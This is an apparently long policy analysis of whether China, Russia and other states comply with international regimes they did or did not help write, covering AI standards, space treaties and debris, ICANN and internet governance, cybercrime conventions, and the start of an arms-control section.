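China's policy is now both to adopt international standards and to help write them. The National Standardization Development Outline, which the Communist Party and the government issued in October 2021, called for China to convert more than 85 percent of relevant international standards into national ones by 2025 and to play a larger role in international bodies. A high conversion rate would be evidence that China accepts rules others wrote, but the government decides which standards are relevant and may change a standard when adopting it.

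Artificial intelligence gives China a chance to take part in setting standards from the beginning. ISO and the IEC created a joint subcommittee for AI standards in 2017. An American body provides its secretariat, but the subcommittee first met in Beijing, in April 2018, and its first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei. In 2024 China's industry ministry and three other agencies aimed to create at least fifty new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, and to take part in at least twenty international ones. The ITU is also expanding its work on AI. In Doha, its members made AI standards for security and interoperability one of their priorities, according to CircleID.

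ISO/IEC 42001, one of the subcommittee's best-known standards, was published in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems. China adopted it as a national standard the following year. China gave up little by doing so, because the standard is voluntary for companies and sets out management procedures without limiting what a model may do.

The Chinese government wrote its own binding rule on labelling AI-generated content. A mandatory national standard, in effect since September 2025, specifies how online services must label text, images and other content generated by AI. The standard supports domestic regulations on what people in China see online, which Beijing has never waited for an international text to regulate. China took an early seat on the AI subcommittee and has readily adopted a voluntary standard, but the seat has not led the government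 to hand over decisions it considers its own.

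## Did China comply with space rules written without it?

China helped shape many of the telecommunication rules it now follows, but it joined the main space treaties after other states had finished writing them. The most important is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids nuclear weapons in orbit and territorial claims on the Moon, and makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space. States negotiated it in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where the United States and the Soviet Union settled the hardest points. The committee then had twenty-eight members, including India but neither the government in Beijing nor the one in Taipei.

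Taipei signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 and ratified it in 1970. Beijing rejected that signature, along with the others Taipei had made since 1949. It joined COPUOS in November 1980 and then joined the treaties one by one.

| Treaty | Main duty | China joined |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No nuclear weapons in orbit, no territorial claims | December 1983 |
| Rescue Agreement (1968) | Help astronauts in distress and return them | December 1988 |
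| Liability Convention (1972) | Pay for damage that one's space objects cause | December 1988 |
| Registration Convention (1975) | Tell the UN what one has launched | December 1988 |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | Share the benefits of the Moon's resources | Never |

By the end of 1988, China had joined every space treaty that both superpowers had joined. The dates come from the treaty list of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and from a letter in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Outer Space Act 1986 extension to Hong Kong* (1990).

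Committee membership does not seem to determine whether a state joins the Outer Space Treaty. Secure World Foundation (2025), an American research group, counted eighteen committee members that were not parties to the treaty and thirty parties that were not on the committee.

### Registration and liability

States that join the Registration Convention agree to report each launch "as soon as practicable". China reported everything it had launched since April 1993 in a single note in June 1996, according to *Information Furnished in Conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (1996), from the UN's space office, UNOOSA. The convention sets no fixed deadline, so the delay was poor practice but not clearly a breach. China may have been in no hurry because registration brings a state almost no benefit, whereas a satellite frequency filing protects the operator that makes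 it.

Liability mattered more to China because it wanted to sell launches. In the late 1980s the United States required an agreement on liability, among other conditions, before it would let American-built satellites fly on Chinese rockets. Before the first such launch, of AsiaSat in April 1990, the British National Space Centre (1990) noted a report that China had agreed to take responsibility for all damage the launch might cause to other states. China accepted a rule it had not written because foreign customers would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

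Nobody has tested that promise with a large claim. The one well-known case under the convention involves the Soviet Union, which helped to write it. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid half.

China has also kept the central bans in the Outer Space Treaty, as far as anyone knows, but they have rarely constrained it. In 2021 it tested a vehicle that travelled most of the way around the world before gliding down. American officials described it as a weapon, and China described it as a spacecraft. The treaty bans nuclear weapons "in orbit" and is usually read as allowing missiles that come down before completing a full orbit. The Soviet Union deployed such missiles in the 1960s, soon after helping to draft the ban.

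### The 2007 anti-satellite test

On 11 January 2007 China fired a missile from Xichang at one of its own ageing weather satellites, FengYun-1C. The missile released a kill vehicle, which steered into the satellite at an altitude of 865 km and destroyed it by the force of the collision. China had tested the system in 2005 and 2006 without hitting anything, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). China gave no warning of the 2007 test and did not confirm it until 23 January.

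The collision made 3,536 pieces of debris large enough to track, or more than about 10 cm across. The altitude made this far worse because there is almost no air at 865 km to slow the fragments. At 250 km, the thin upper air would drag them down within weeks or months. CelesTrak's *Chinese ASAT Test*, an analysis by a satellite-tracking site, forecast that 79 percent of the pieces then catalogued would still be in orbit a century later. According to the Congressional Research Service, US Air Force Space Command said the debris raised the risk of collision for about 700 spacecraft.

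A Chinese astronomer put the debris from all of China's space activity up to December 2006 at "more than 300" pieces. The American catalogue of July 2007 listed 2,296. Both figures appear in *China Says Work Under Way to Mitigate Space Junk*, a 2007 Space.com article.

No treaty prohibited the test. The Outer Space Treaty does require a state to consult others first if it has reason to believe its activity could harmfully interfere with theirs. On a plain reading, China should have consulted other states, and it did not. But no government formally invoked the clause, and the United States had not consulted anyone before destroying one of its own satellites in 1985.

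The guidelines on debris were much clearer. The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), which brings together the main space agencies, adopted a set by consensus in October 2002, according to UNOOSA's *Space Debris Mitigation Standards*. They advise against destroying spacecraft on purpose and recommend that any deliberate break-up happen low enough for the fragments to fall quickly. China had no part in writing the Outer Space Treaty, but it had been an IADC member since the mid-1990s and took part in negotiating the rule that its test most plainly broke.

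The UN was meanwhile turning the IADC text into its own guidelines. The Arms Control Association reported that a COPUOS subcommittee that included China adopted them in February 2007, the month after the test. Guideline 4 in UNOOSA's text repeats that states should avoid deliberate destruction that leaves long-lived debris. Both sets of guidelines are voluntary, so China broke no legal duty under either.

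### Who in China knew the rule?

In October 2006 a Chinese white paper said that the country "actively participated" in the IADC, but three months later an anti-satellite test by its armed forces created the worst debris cloud in history. Carnegie Endowment (2007), writing soon after the test, thought it likely that the foreign ministry had not known about it and that few leaders outside the military units involved had. Saunders and Lutes, at the US National Defense University, judged that senior leaders had almost certainly approved the weapons programme, but that China's clumsy answers afterwards pointed to poor coordination inside the government. Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis, in a talk summarised in Carnegie Endowment's *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (2007), also warned against treating China as a single rational decision maker.

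These inferences rest on silence and private conversations, but events at the IADC are consistent with them. China cancelled the meeting it was due to host in April 2007, and the committee met in Toulouse in July instead. There, NASA's chief debris scientist bluntly described the damage to the heads of delegation, and the Chinese replied that the committee should keep to technical matters. Officials at the meeting told SpaceNews, a trade newspaper, that the Chinese delegates clearly had little influence over their own military.

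If so, the engineers who had learned the norm through years of membership did not control the missiles. This is a serious problem for the idea that officials bring a regime's norms home with them, because they can influence compliance only if they have some say in the decision.

China's later conduct looks better. It has carried out at least ten known or suspected tests of similar weapons since 2007, and none left long-lived debris. In January 2010, for instance, it intercepted a ballistic missile at about 250 km. The criticism may have had some effect, though China had its own reasons to avoid debris, since it had weather and observation satellites in the same orbits. It also kept the weapon, which became operational according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, and giving that up would have been a much larger sacrifice than no longer creating debris.

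### American, Indian and Russian tests

The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the Outer Space Treaty, and India sat on the committee that negotiated it. All three have also destroyed satellites.

| Test | Altitude | Trackable pieces | When the debris fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, September 1985 | Above 500 km | About 285 | By 2004 |
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | 3,536 | Most still in orbit |
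| United States, February 2008 | About 250 km | About 175 | Within two years |
| India, March 2019 | About 280 km | About 130 | By 2022 |
| Russia, November 2021 | About 480 km | Over 1,500 | Mostly by 2025 |

From the 1960s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union also tested a satellite that manoeuvred close to its target and exploded. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all four countries' tests, of which 2,773 remain in orbit. China's single test accounts for about half of the total.

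China therefore did the most damage. But Russia's test is the worse breach in one respect, because it came fourteen years after the UN guidelines and after the destruction of FengYun-1C had shown the consequences. The American test of 2008 and the Indian test come closest to respecting the guidelines, since both governments chose low targets. Even so, Indian officials had predicted that their debris would be gone in 45 days, and more than fifty pieces were still in orbit after four months, according to The Verge's *More than 50 pieces of debris remain in space*. Whether a state helped write space law does not explain how careful its test was.

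Founding membership also doesn't predict who wants a stricter rule. China's defence white papers of 2002 and 2004 called for a treaty against weapons in space, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test* points out. Washington rejected new limits, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Anti-Satellite Weapon Experiment; What Now?* argued in 2007 that this had left China legally free to test. But in 2022 the United States pledged to stop destructive missile tests against satellites and sponsored a UN resolution asking others to do the same. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Critics said the proposal ignored weapons based in space and the development of anti-satellite weapons. The criticism had some merit, but China and Russia also had an interest in the outcome. The treaty they had proposed in 2008 would have banned weapons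 placed in orbit while leaving states free to develop missiles fired from the ground.

### Falling rockets and the 2019 guidelines

By the 2010s China was helping to draft space rules from the start. It sat on the COPUOS working group on the long-term sustainability of space activities, which began work in 2010, and in June 2019 it joined the consensus on twenty-one voluntary guidelines. Under one guideline, states should address the risks of uncontrolled re-entry, when a large object falls from orbit and can't be steered.

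Less than a year later China first flew the Long March 5B, which it used to build its space station. Most rockets drop their largest stage before reaching orbit. The Long March 5B's core stage, about 30 metres long and weighing more than 20 tonnes, went into orbit and could not restart its engines to come down at a chosen place. Four of these stages fell uncontrolled between 2020 and 2022. Nobody was hurt, but residents of Côte d'Ivoire found what seemed to be pieces of the first, others turned up in Borneo after the third, and Spain closed part of its airspace for the fourth.

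The guideline is loosely worded, and engineers had settled the rocket's design years before. But a redesign would have delayed the station, and China did not accept that delay to follow a guideline it had just helped to write. The United States had let its 77-tonne Skylab station fall on Western Australia in 1979, before any such guideline existed.

Smaller rocket stages raise a similar problem. Chinese experts said in 2007 that they were fitting stages with valves to vent leftover fuel and prevent explosions. Yet a Long March 6A stage broke into at least 533 pieces in 2022, and another broke up in July 2026, according to FODNews' *Chinese Long March 6A Upper Stage Breaks Apart in LEO*. The cause is still uncertain, so this may be an engineering failure. Russia had one in February 2007, when a stranded stage exploded because a fault had cancelled the command to empty its tanks. Leaving so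 many stages in high orbits is harder to excuse, and their total mass rose from under 100 tonnes to 252 in about five years.

At COPUOS in May 2025, China again called for fair, law-based governance of space. Exovera's *China International Space Law* (2025) contrasts such statements with Chinese conduct that has "undermined space safety". This criticism is fair on debris, but China's record on the binding treaties is much like that of other states.

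### Exclusion and the rival programmes

Fifteen states, including the United States, Russia, Japan and Canada, signed the agreement on the International Space Station in 1998. China was not among them, and American opposition kept it out afterwards. In 2011 Congress went further and passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without specific permission. Congress has renewed it in its yearly spending laws. Representative Frank Wolf, after whom the amendment is named, cited espionage and human rights.

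Part of this exclusion followed from China's conduct. Presidents Bush and Hu agreed in April 2006 to explore working together in space, including on the Moon and on avoiding debris. NASA dropped the plan after the anti-satellite test, according to The Washington Times (2007). Comparisons will show excluded states to be less cooperative than included ones, but in this case some of the bad conduct came before the exclusion.

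The dates also show that exclusion did not cause China's space station. In 1992 China's leaders approved a human spaceflight programme with a station as the final step, and they approved construction in September 2010, seven months before the Wolf Amendment. Exclusion probably made the spending easier to defend at home, since China could not buy a place on anyone else's station. It is doubtful that exclusion sped up the work, since China had aimed to finish around 2020 but finished in late 2022.

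In October 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for lunar activity that the eight had negotiated. The Accords apply the Outer Space Treaty to matters such as sharing scientific data, and state that extracting resources is not in itself a territorial claim. They had 77 signatories by 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

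China and Russia agreed in March 2021 to build the International Lunar Research Station. According to RIA Novosti, the Russian space agency Roscosmos said in October 2026 that the project's members were sixteen countries, including China and Russia, and two international organisations. Xinhua's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026) gives seventeen countries and organisations, which matches Roscosmos's total if it leaves out China. Many other partners are universities or companies. In 2024 the project's chief designer was aiming for fifty countries.

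Chinese officials had publicly discussed a lunar research base by early 2019, so the Accords cannot have caused the project. Russia had not been excluded, since NASA had offered it a part in a planned station orbiting the Moon, but it objected that the programme was too American. Exclusion most clearly affected China's choice of partners. With NASA closed to it, China had more reason to recruit its own coalition, and Russia, unhappy with a junior role, was available.

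The two groups overlap. Thailand and Senegal belong to both, according to Payload, a space news outlet, and France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland have signed the Accords and put instruments on Chinese lunar missions, as AIP noted. The Chinese and Russian partners have not published their principles, but Secure World Foundation's *Lunar Space Cooperation Initiatives* (2024) predicts that they will resemble the Accords, because both groups plan permanent bases and mining. So far exclusion has led to a second organisation, but China still accepts the 1967 treaty.

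### The Moon Agreement

Helping to draft the Moon Agreement did not lead the two strongest space powers to join it. The Soviet Union proposed a draft in 1971, and it and the United States bargained over the text in COPUOS for most of the decade. The General Assembly adopted the agreement without a vote in December 1979, but neither superpower signed it.

The obstacle to the Moon Agreement was a clause declaring the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind". It committed the parties to set up an international regime once mining became feasible and to share the benefits fairly. The Soviet Union had resisted the phrase for years before giving way. American negotiators had accepted it, but supporters of space settlement feared that it would stifle private mining, and their campaign turned senators against it. India, which also took part in the negotiations, signed the agreement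 in 1982 but never ratified it. Saudi Arabia, which had signed the Artemis Accords in 2022, left the agreement in January 2024, and only seventeen states are parties today.

The same committee, led by the same two powers and working by consensus, had produced the Outer Space Treaty twelve years earlier. That treaty mostly prohibited things the two powers had little wish to do. The Moon Agreement would have required them to share something they might one day want, and neither accepted it despite spending eight years on the wording.

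## Has being left out at the start kept China and Russia out of internet governance?

The Moon Agreement failed even though both superpowers had drafted it. The internet is closer to the opposite case. American engineers and officials built its system of names and addresses with hardly any Chinese or Russian involvement, and both countries have relied on it ever since. Yet their governments have complained for more than twenty years about who runs it, and neither has joined the older of the two main cybercrime treaties.

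### The root and the American contract

When someone types a web address ending in .cn, the computer has to find the numerical address of the machine that holds the site. In the basic procedure, a program called a resolver queries a root server, which lists every possible ending and the servers responsible for it. The root server directs the resolver to the .cn servers, which lead it to the right machine.

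The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates this list, known as the root zone, and the distribution of numerical addresses. ICANN is a private non-profit company founded in California in 1998 with American government backing. Until 2016 it did this work under contract to the US Commerce Department, which had to approve each change to the root zone.

No law requires a country to use ICANN's root. But if China ran its own root, with the same domain endings pointing to different servers, Chinese users would reach different sites from everyone else, and much of their foreign email would be lost or misdirected. The root is therefore a coordination regime, much like a frequency plan.

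Other governments had only an advisory role. They sit on ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, which has met alongside every ICANN meeting since 1999. ICANN (2009) described it as neither a decision-making body nor an intergovernmental organisation. According to the committee's *GAC Chairman's report to WGIG* (2005), it had more than 100 members by early 2005, counting both governments and international bodies, but together they had less formal power over the root than the Commerce Department.

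### China's eight-year absence

Beijing and Taiwan both took part in the committee at first. The technology reporter Nick Patience wrote that Taiwan and Hong Kong attended an early meeting as separate "economies", which avoided the question of whether they were countries. Beijing objected to Taiwan's status and stopped sending officials in 2001. An undated member list in Portuguese, *Composição do GAC*, includes Hong Kong but not China. It probably dates from 2003 to 2006, because it also includes Serbia and Montenegro, which had that name only in those years.

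China returned to the GAC in 2009. *Composição do GAC* (2009), a membership list from June, includes both China and "Chinese Taipei", the name Taiwan uses at the Olympics. The name was probably part of the compromise.

China also had a practical reason to return, since it wanted web addresses entirely in Chinese script. Ermert (2009), in *Special Report*, named China, Korea and Japan as the countries that had pushed hardest for such addresses. At ICANN's meeting in Sydney that June, its chairman said the first announcements could come at the next meeting. The board also set up a working group with the governments to discuss giving them a larger role. In 2010 ICANN approved Chinese-script address endings for China, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

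China's absence is a useful test because the same government was in the committee, then out of it for eight years, then back. Its technical compliance barely changed. China's national registry kept .cn in the common root throughout. ICANN held a meeting in Shanghai in October 2002, and the Chinese computer scientist Qian Hualin sat on its board from 2003 to 2006. China also introduced its own Chinese-script domain endings, which led press reports in 2006 to suggest that it was leaving the common root. But these endings worked only for users whose software or internet provider supported them, and ordinary addresses still went through the common root.

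China has interfered with the domain name system to censor websites. Its filters forge replies to queries about banned sites, giving false addresses. They did this while China was absent from the committee and continued after it returned, though ICANN had no rule that clearly forbade a country from filtering its own network. In March 2010, network operators in Chile noticed that some of their queries had reached a copy of a root server in Beijing and come back with false addresses for sites such as Facebook. The Swedish organisation that ran the server took the Beijing copy offline for a time.

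In a doctoral thesis on China and internet governance, Nanni concludes that the government chose domestic controls rather than a separate internet because Chinese companies and institutions wanted to keep the benefits of a global network. Nanni also finds that these companies and institutions adapted to ICANN's way of working as their influence in it grew. This might be a sign of socialisation, but growing influence would give them a reason to like the system anyway. Chinese engineers kept attending during the eight years when officials stayed away, so that period shows only that compliance did not depend on the government's own presence.

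Russia came to ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee later still. The committee's *GAC Communiqué* (2009) records that Russia attended the October 2009 meeting in Seoul as an "invited country". It obtained a Cyrillic domain ending the next year. In 2019 Russia passed a law meant to let its part of the internet run without the rest, but it has kept using the common root. Staying proved safe after the 2022 invasion, when ICANN refused Ukraine's request to revoke .ru.

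### The end of American stewardship

The Commerce Department's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. Before then, a registry that wanted to change its entry in the root zone applied to ICANN, which checked the request and passed it to the Commerce Department for approval. An American company, Verisign, then edited the root zone file. When the contract expired, changes no longer needed the government's approval, but the rest of the procedure stayed mostly unchanged. ICANN is still a Californian company, so American courts still have jurisdiction over it.

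New rules also made the board answerable to ICANN's participants, including governments, who can now act together to reject a budget or remove directors. The board needs a 60 percent vote to reject advice from the governmental committee if no committee member formally objects to that advice. The political scientist Milton Mueller warned around this time that the committee's growing role was a problem. Any single government can prevent the committee from reaching full consensus, so neither China nor Russia could use the 60 percent rule without the agreement of the United States, although some American politicians said the change would hand the internet to those two countries.

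China helped design the new arrangement. According to the Internet Governance Project (2018), Mueller's research group, China was well represented in the talks, and Li Xiaodong, a former head of the Chinese registry, sat on the group that coordinated them. So China could influence the rules seven years after its officials returned. The new arrangement can't have made China much more compliant, because China was already following the technical rules, but it did end the privilege that most clearly set the United States apart from every other government.

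The argument about whether governments should be in charge continued. A UN summit in 2005 had created the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss policy but decide nothing. CircleID's *China Calls for End to Internet Governance Forum* (2009) reported that in May 2009 China wanted to replace the forum with talks among governments. A week earlier a European commissioner, Viviane Reding, had proposed that a "G12" of governments oversee ICANN, so the states that had stayed away were not the only ones dissatisfied.

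In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of the summit's work. It made the Forum permanent and reaffirmed that companies, engineers and civil society should share in internet governance with states. It created no intergovernmental body to supervise ICANN, and states can still dispute how much authority they should have. China let the resolution pass without a vote, although it had once wanted to end the Forum.

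### Why the United States refused the Dubai treaty

In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone and data traffic crosses borders. Russia, with support from China and several Arab states, proposed a chapter that would have given governments explicit rights over the internet, including its names and addresses. The United States and its allies objected, and the sponsors withdrew the proposal.

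The final text was much milder, but four parts remained in dispute:

- an article on the security of networks
- an article on "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", or spam
- a clause in the preamble recognising states' right of access to international telecommunication services
- a non-binding resolution that gave all governments an equal role in internet governance

The preamble clause passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions, and soon afterwards the American delegation announced that it would not sign. Of the 144 delegations entitled to vote, 89 signed, including those of China, Russia and Brazil. Britain, Japan, India and most of the European Union also declined.

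The American delegation argued that the treaty should not deal with the internet at all. Identifying spam, for example, requires examining messages, so a government could cite the article on spam to justify inspecting them. Supporters replied that the binding text never mentioned the internet and expressly excluded the content of communications. They were right about the wording, but the Americans had reason to worry about how governments would use it, given what some of them had proposed a few days earlier.

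The United States had therefore taken a full part in the talks, defeated the proposal it most disliked, and still refused the result. As with the 1906 radio convention, it had helped draft a treaty it then did not accept. This time refusing had few consequences, because the 1988 treaty still applied between the United States and the signatories, and the internet worked just as well without the new one. Signing had few consequences for China and Russia too, since the text required little of them that they weren't already doing.

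### Two treaties on cybercrime

Cybercrime allows a more direct test, because there are two treaties on it with similar contents but different founders. Both require states to criminalise hacking and related acts, give their police powers to collect electronic evidence, and help with each other's investigations.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafted the first treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, between 1997 and 2001. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa took part as observers. The treaty opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001 and is usually called the Budapest Convention. It had 82 parties by 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

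At least thirty-four of these parties had no part in the drafting, since they neither belong to the Council nor observed the talks. Papua New Guinea joined in May 2026, almost 25 years after the text was fixed. Brazil had long cited its absence from the drafting as a reason to stay out, but it joined in 2022. South Africa, which did help to draft the convention, signed in 2001 but has never ratified it. Taking part in the drafting is therefore neither necessary for a state to join nor enough to ensure that it does.

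China and India have still not joined. Neither took part in the drafting, and both have objected to that, so their refusal fits the claim about founders. Russia is harder to explain this way because it was present at the drafting and also stayed out.

### Russia and Article 32(b)

Russia joined the Council of Europe in 1996 and helped prepare the convention. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, Russia was the only Council member that never signed it.

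Russia's stated objection was to Article 32(b), which lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another without that country's permission, provided that someone with lawful authority over the data freely consents. If Russia were a party, police in Madrid investigating a fraud could read a local witness's mailbox on a server in Moscow with the witness's consent, without asking the Russian government. The convention lists the articles from which a state may exempt itself, and Article 32 is not among them, so Russia could not join and opt out of it.

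Russia had accepted almost the same rule two years before the convention opened. In October 1999, the Group of Eight (G8), which included Russia and seven other large economies, adopted principles in Moscow on access to data abroad. Like Article 32(b), the principles, published by the US Department of Justice (1999), allow access with "lawful and voluntary consent" and without the other state's authorisation. They differ from Article 32(b) in two ways that might have mattered to Russia. They were not a binding treaty, and they included a recommendation, absent from Article 32(b), that the searching state consider notifying the other state.

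An American investigation also gave Russia some reason to worry about how foreign police might behave. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a sham job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. The Russian security service later opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents. Article 32(b) would not have authorised the copying, though, because the hackers had not consented.

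In November 2005 President Putin ordered the government to sign the Convention on Cybercrime, with a statement that Russia would decide later whether to join, depending on whether the members might revise Article 32(b). They did not, and he withdrew the order in March 2008, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Putin defies Convention on Cybercrime* (2008). At the time, one Russian expert called the demand for revision reasonable, while another did not see how signing would reduce Russia's sovereignty.

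Alexander Seger, former executive secretary of the Council of Europe's committee on the convention, argued in Just Security in October 2025 that Article 32(b) was not the real obstacle. In his view, Russia had little interest in effective cooperation against cybercrime, and most other members rejected its belief that states should control the information their citizens see. Seger knows the history well, but he spent years defending the convention. A government that never wanted to cooperate would also have had no obvious reason to order the convention signed in 2005. Russia may have been undecided then and grown more hostile later.

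On either account, Russia refused because of what joining would require and who its partners would be. Its conduct also helps in interpreting China's, because the two governments held similar views on sovereignty and information control and faced the same text. Russia stayed out even though it took part in the drafting, so China, which did not take part, might have stayed out even if it had. The comparison can't show whether Russia would have joined if it had won the changes it wanted, because it didn't have enough influence to remove the clause.

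### The treaty that Russia started

Russia lobbied unsuccessfully for a UN treaty on cybercrime at a conference in Brazil in 2010. It tried again with a draft in 2017, and in December 2019 the General Assembly agreed, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the European Union's members voted against the proposal. The talks began in New York four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024.

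Russia got its treaty but lost most of the arguments over its contents. It wanted to add crimes such as extremism and incitement to subversion, and it supported an unsuccessful attempt by Iran to remove human rights safeguards. According to Seger, the negotiators copied the core of the text from the Budapest Convention. A coalition mostly of that convention's supporters largely determined the outcome, although many of them had voted against holding the talks.

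The UN convention has no equivalent of Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, which Russia had objected to for twenty years, and it includes an article on protecting state sovereignty. The two treaties therefore differ too much to isolate the effect of Russia having started one of them. If Russia accepts the UN convention after refusing Budapest, the reason may be pride in having started the treaty, the missing clause, or both.

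The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and China and Russia signed it that day. Russia's Prosecutor General signed for Russia, and Interfax's *Russian prosecutor general signs UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) says his office had initiated the treaty. India signed in September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

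Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that ninety-six countries had signed the convention by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it. Those three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The convention needs forty ratifications to take effect, so it does not yet bind any country. The table compares six larger states, all of which took part in the UN talks.

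| State | Helped draft Budapest? | Budapest Convention | UN convention, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | Never signed | Signed, not ratified |
| China | No | Not a party | Signed, not ratified |
| India | No | Not a party | Signed, not ratified |
| Brazil | No | Joined in 2022 | Signed, not ratified |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Party | Signed, not ratified |
| United States | Yes | Party | Not signed |

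Britain and the United States both helped to write the Budapest Convention, voted against starting the UN talks, took part in them anyway and let the final text pass. Britain then signed the UN treaty, but the United States did not. A State Department spokesperson said in October 2025 that Washington "continues to review the treaty", according to Malwarebytes' *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025). The United States can still sign until 31 December 2026.

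### What the signatures are worth

Signing has so far required very little of Russia or China. Seger calls Russia the largest single source of cybercrime and says its government tolerates criminal groups as long as they attack foreign targets. Russia could have prosecuted those groups without a treaty. Arrests by Russian police at the request of a government Moscow dislikes would be better evidence of commitment, but there is no sign of any in the convention's first year.

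The first ratifications also came with exemptions. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Qatar rejected three articles, on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It said they contradicted Islamic law, its legislation and its social values. Vietnam hosted the signing of the treaty, informally called the Hanoi Convention, but declared that it would apply the provisions in accordance with its constitution and domestic law.

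Russia plans similar exemptions from the treaty it initiated. In August 2026 Meduza reported that the government would submit the convention to parliament by the end of the year and ratify it with reservations, though it had not said which. Under the convention, if two parties cannot settle a dispute by negotiation or arrange arbitration within six months, either may take it to the International Court of Justice. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* points out that this could allow other states to sue Russia over its cyber operations. Russia could opt out of this clause when it ratifies, as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam did.

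Russia is still trying to change the contents of the UN Cybercrime Convention. When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also agreed to negotiate a supplementary protocol that could add more crimes, and governments will meet in January 2027 to consider it. They have not even agreed on the rules for meetings of the convention's members. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that talks in January 2026 broke down over how far campaigners and other outside groups could take part.

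## What happens when the rules demand restraint or inspection?

The cybercrime treaties have so far required little of their signatories. In arms control, states agree to give up weapons or profitable sales, and sometimes to let foreign inspectors check that they have done so. Arms control is therefore the closest precedent for international oversight of advanced AI, which would probably also have to restrain governments and verify what they do.

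China helped to write two of the five regimes below and was absent when other states wrote the other three.

| Regime | China's part | Outside checks on China | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Absent, joined in 1984 | Inspection of civil sites that China offers | China stopped reporting its civil plutonium |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Absent, joined in 1992 | None on its weapons | Help for Pakistan, growing arsenal |
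| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | Absent, applied in 2004 without success | None | Missile parts for Iran and Pakistan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Negotiated it, ratified in 1997 | Regular inspections | Research on toxins and drugs |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Negotiated it, signed in 1996, has not ratified | Monitoring stations, but no inspections yet | Alleged secret test in 2020 |

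China's record looks worst in the missile regime, which excluded it, and best in the two treaties it helped write. This fits the claim that founders comply better, but those two treaties also have the strongest checks, and each regime requires a different sacrifice.

### Status without a seat at the talks

The NPT of 1968 recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. China first tested a bomb in October 1964, so it qualified, even though it had not helped to write the treaty and had denounced it for years. In the earlier model's terms, the drafters still set the rule for China close to the one China wanted. France, which had boycotted the talks, got the same status. Both countries joined in 1992.

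India took part in the talks and fared much worse. It sat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the text and argued that the existing nuclear powers should also have to stop building weapons. The final treaty obliged them only to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. India abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and it never signed. It tested its first device in 1974, more than seven years after the cut-off, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, while China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, could keep its own.

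The comparison shows that taking part did not make up for bad terms, but it does not show that taking part is useless, because the treaty offered the two states opposite terms. China has since cited India's position outside the NPT to block it from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports.

The IAEA instead gives status through seats on its Board of Governors. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing board designates seats for the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, and for the most advanced member of any region not represented among the ten. China obtained a seat in the year it joined, and the members agreed to raise the number of seats for the most advanced members from nine to ten so that China would not displace anyone. India, which had helped draft the Statute, has sat on the board since 1957 as the most advanced state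 in its region.

The IAEA can accommodate a power that rises later, unlike a treaty with a fixed cutoff date such as the NPT, because each outgoing board decides again which states are most advanced in nuclear technology. Board members may disagree about which states qualify.

### Nuclear exports

As a recognised nuclear power, China may keep its weapons but must not help other states to acquire them. No inspector checks whether it helps them, so the evidence comes mostly from American intelligence.

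China's early record was poor. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) quotes an American intelligence estimate that the Chinese government told ministries in 1979 to sell surpluses abroad, and that from 1981 China exported nuclear material without IAEA safeguards, mainly to earn foreign currency. The report adds that China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s and 1990s.

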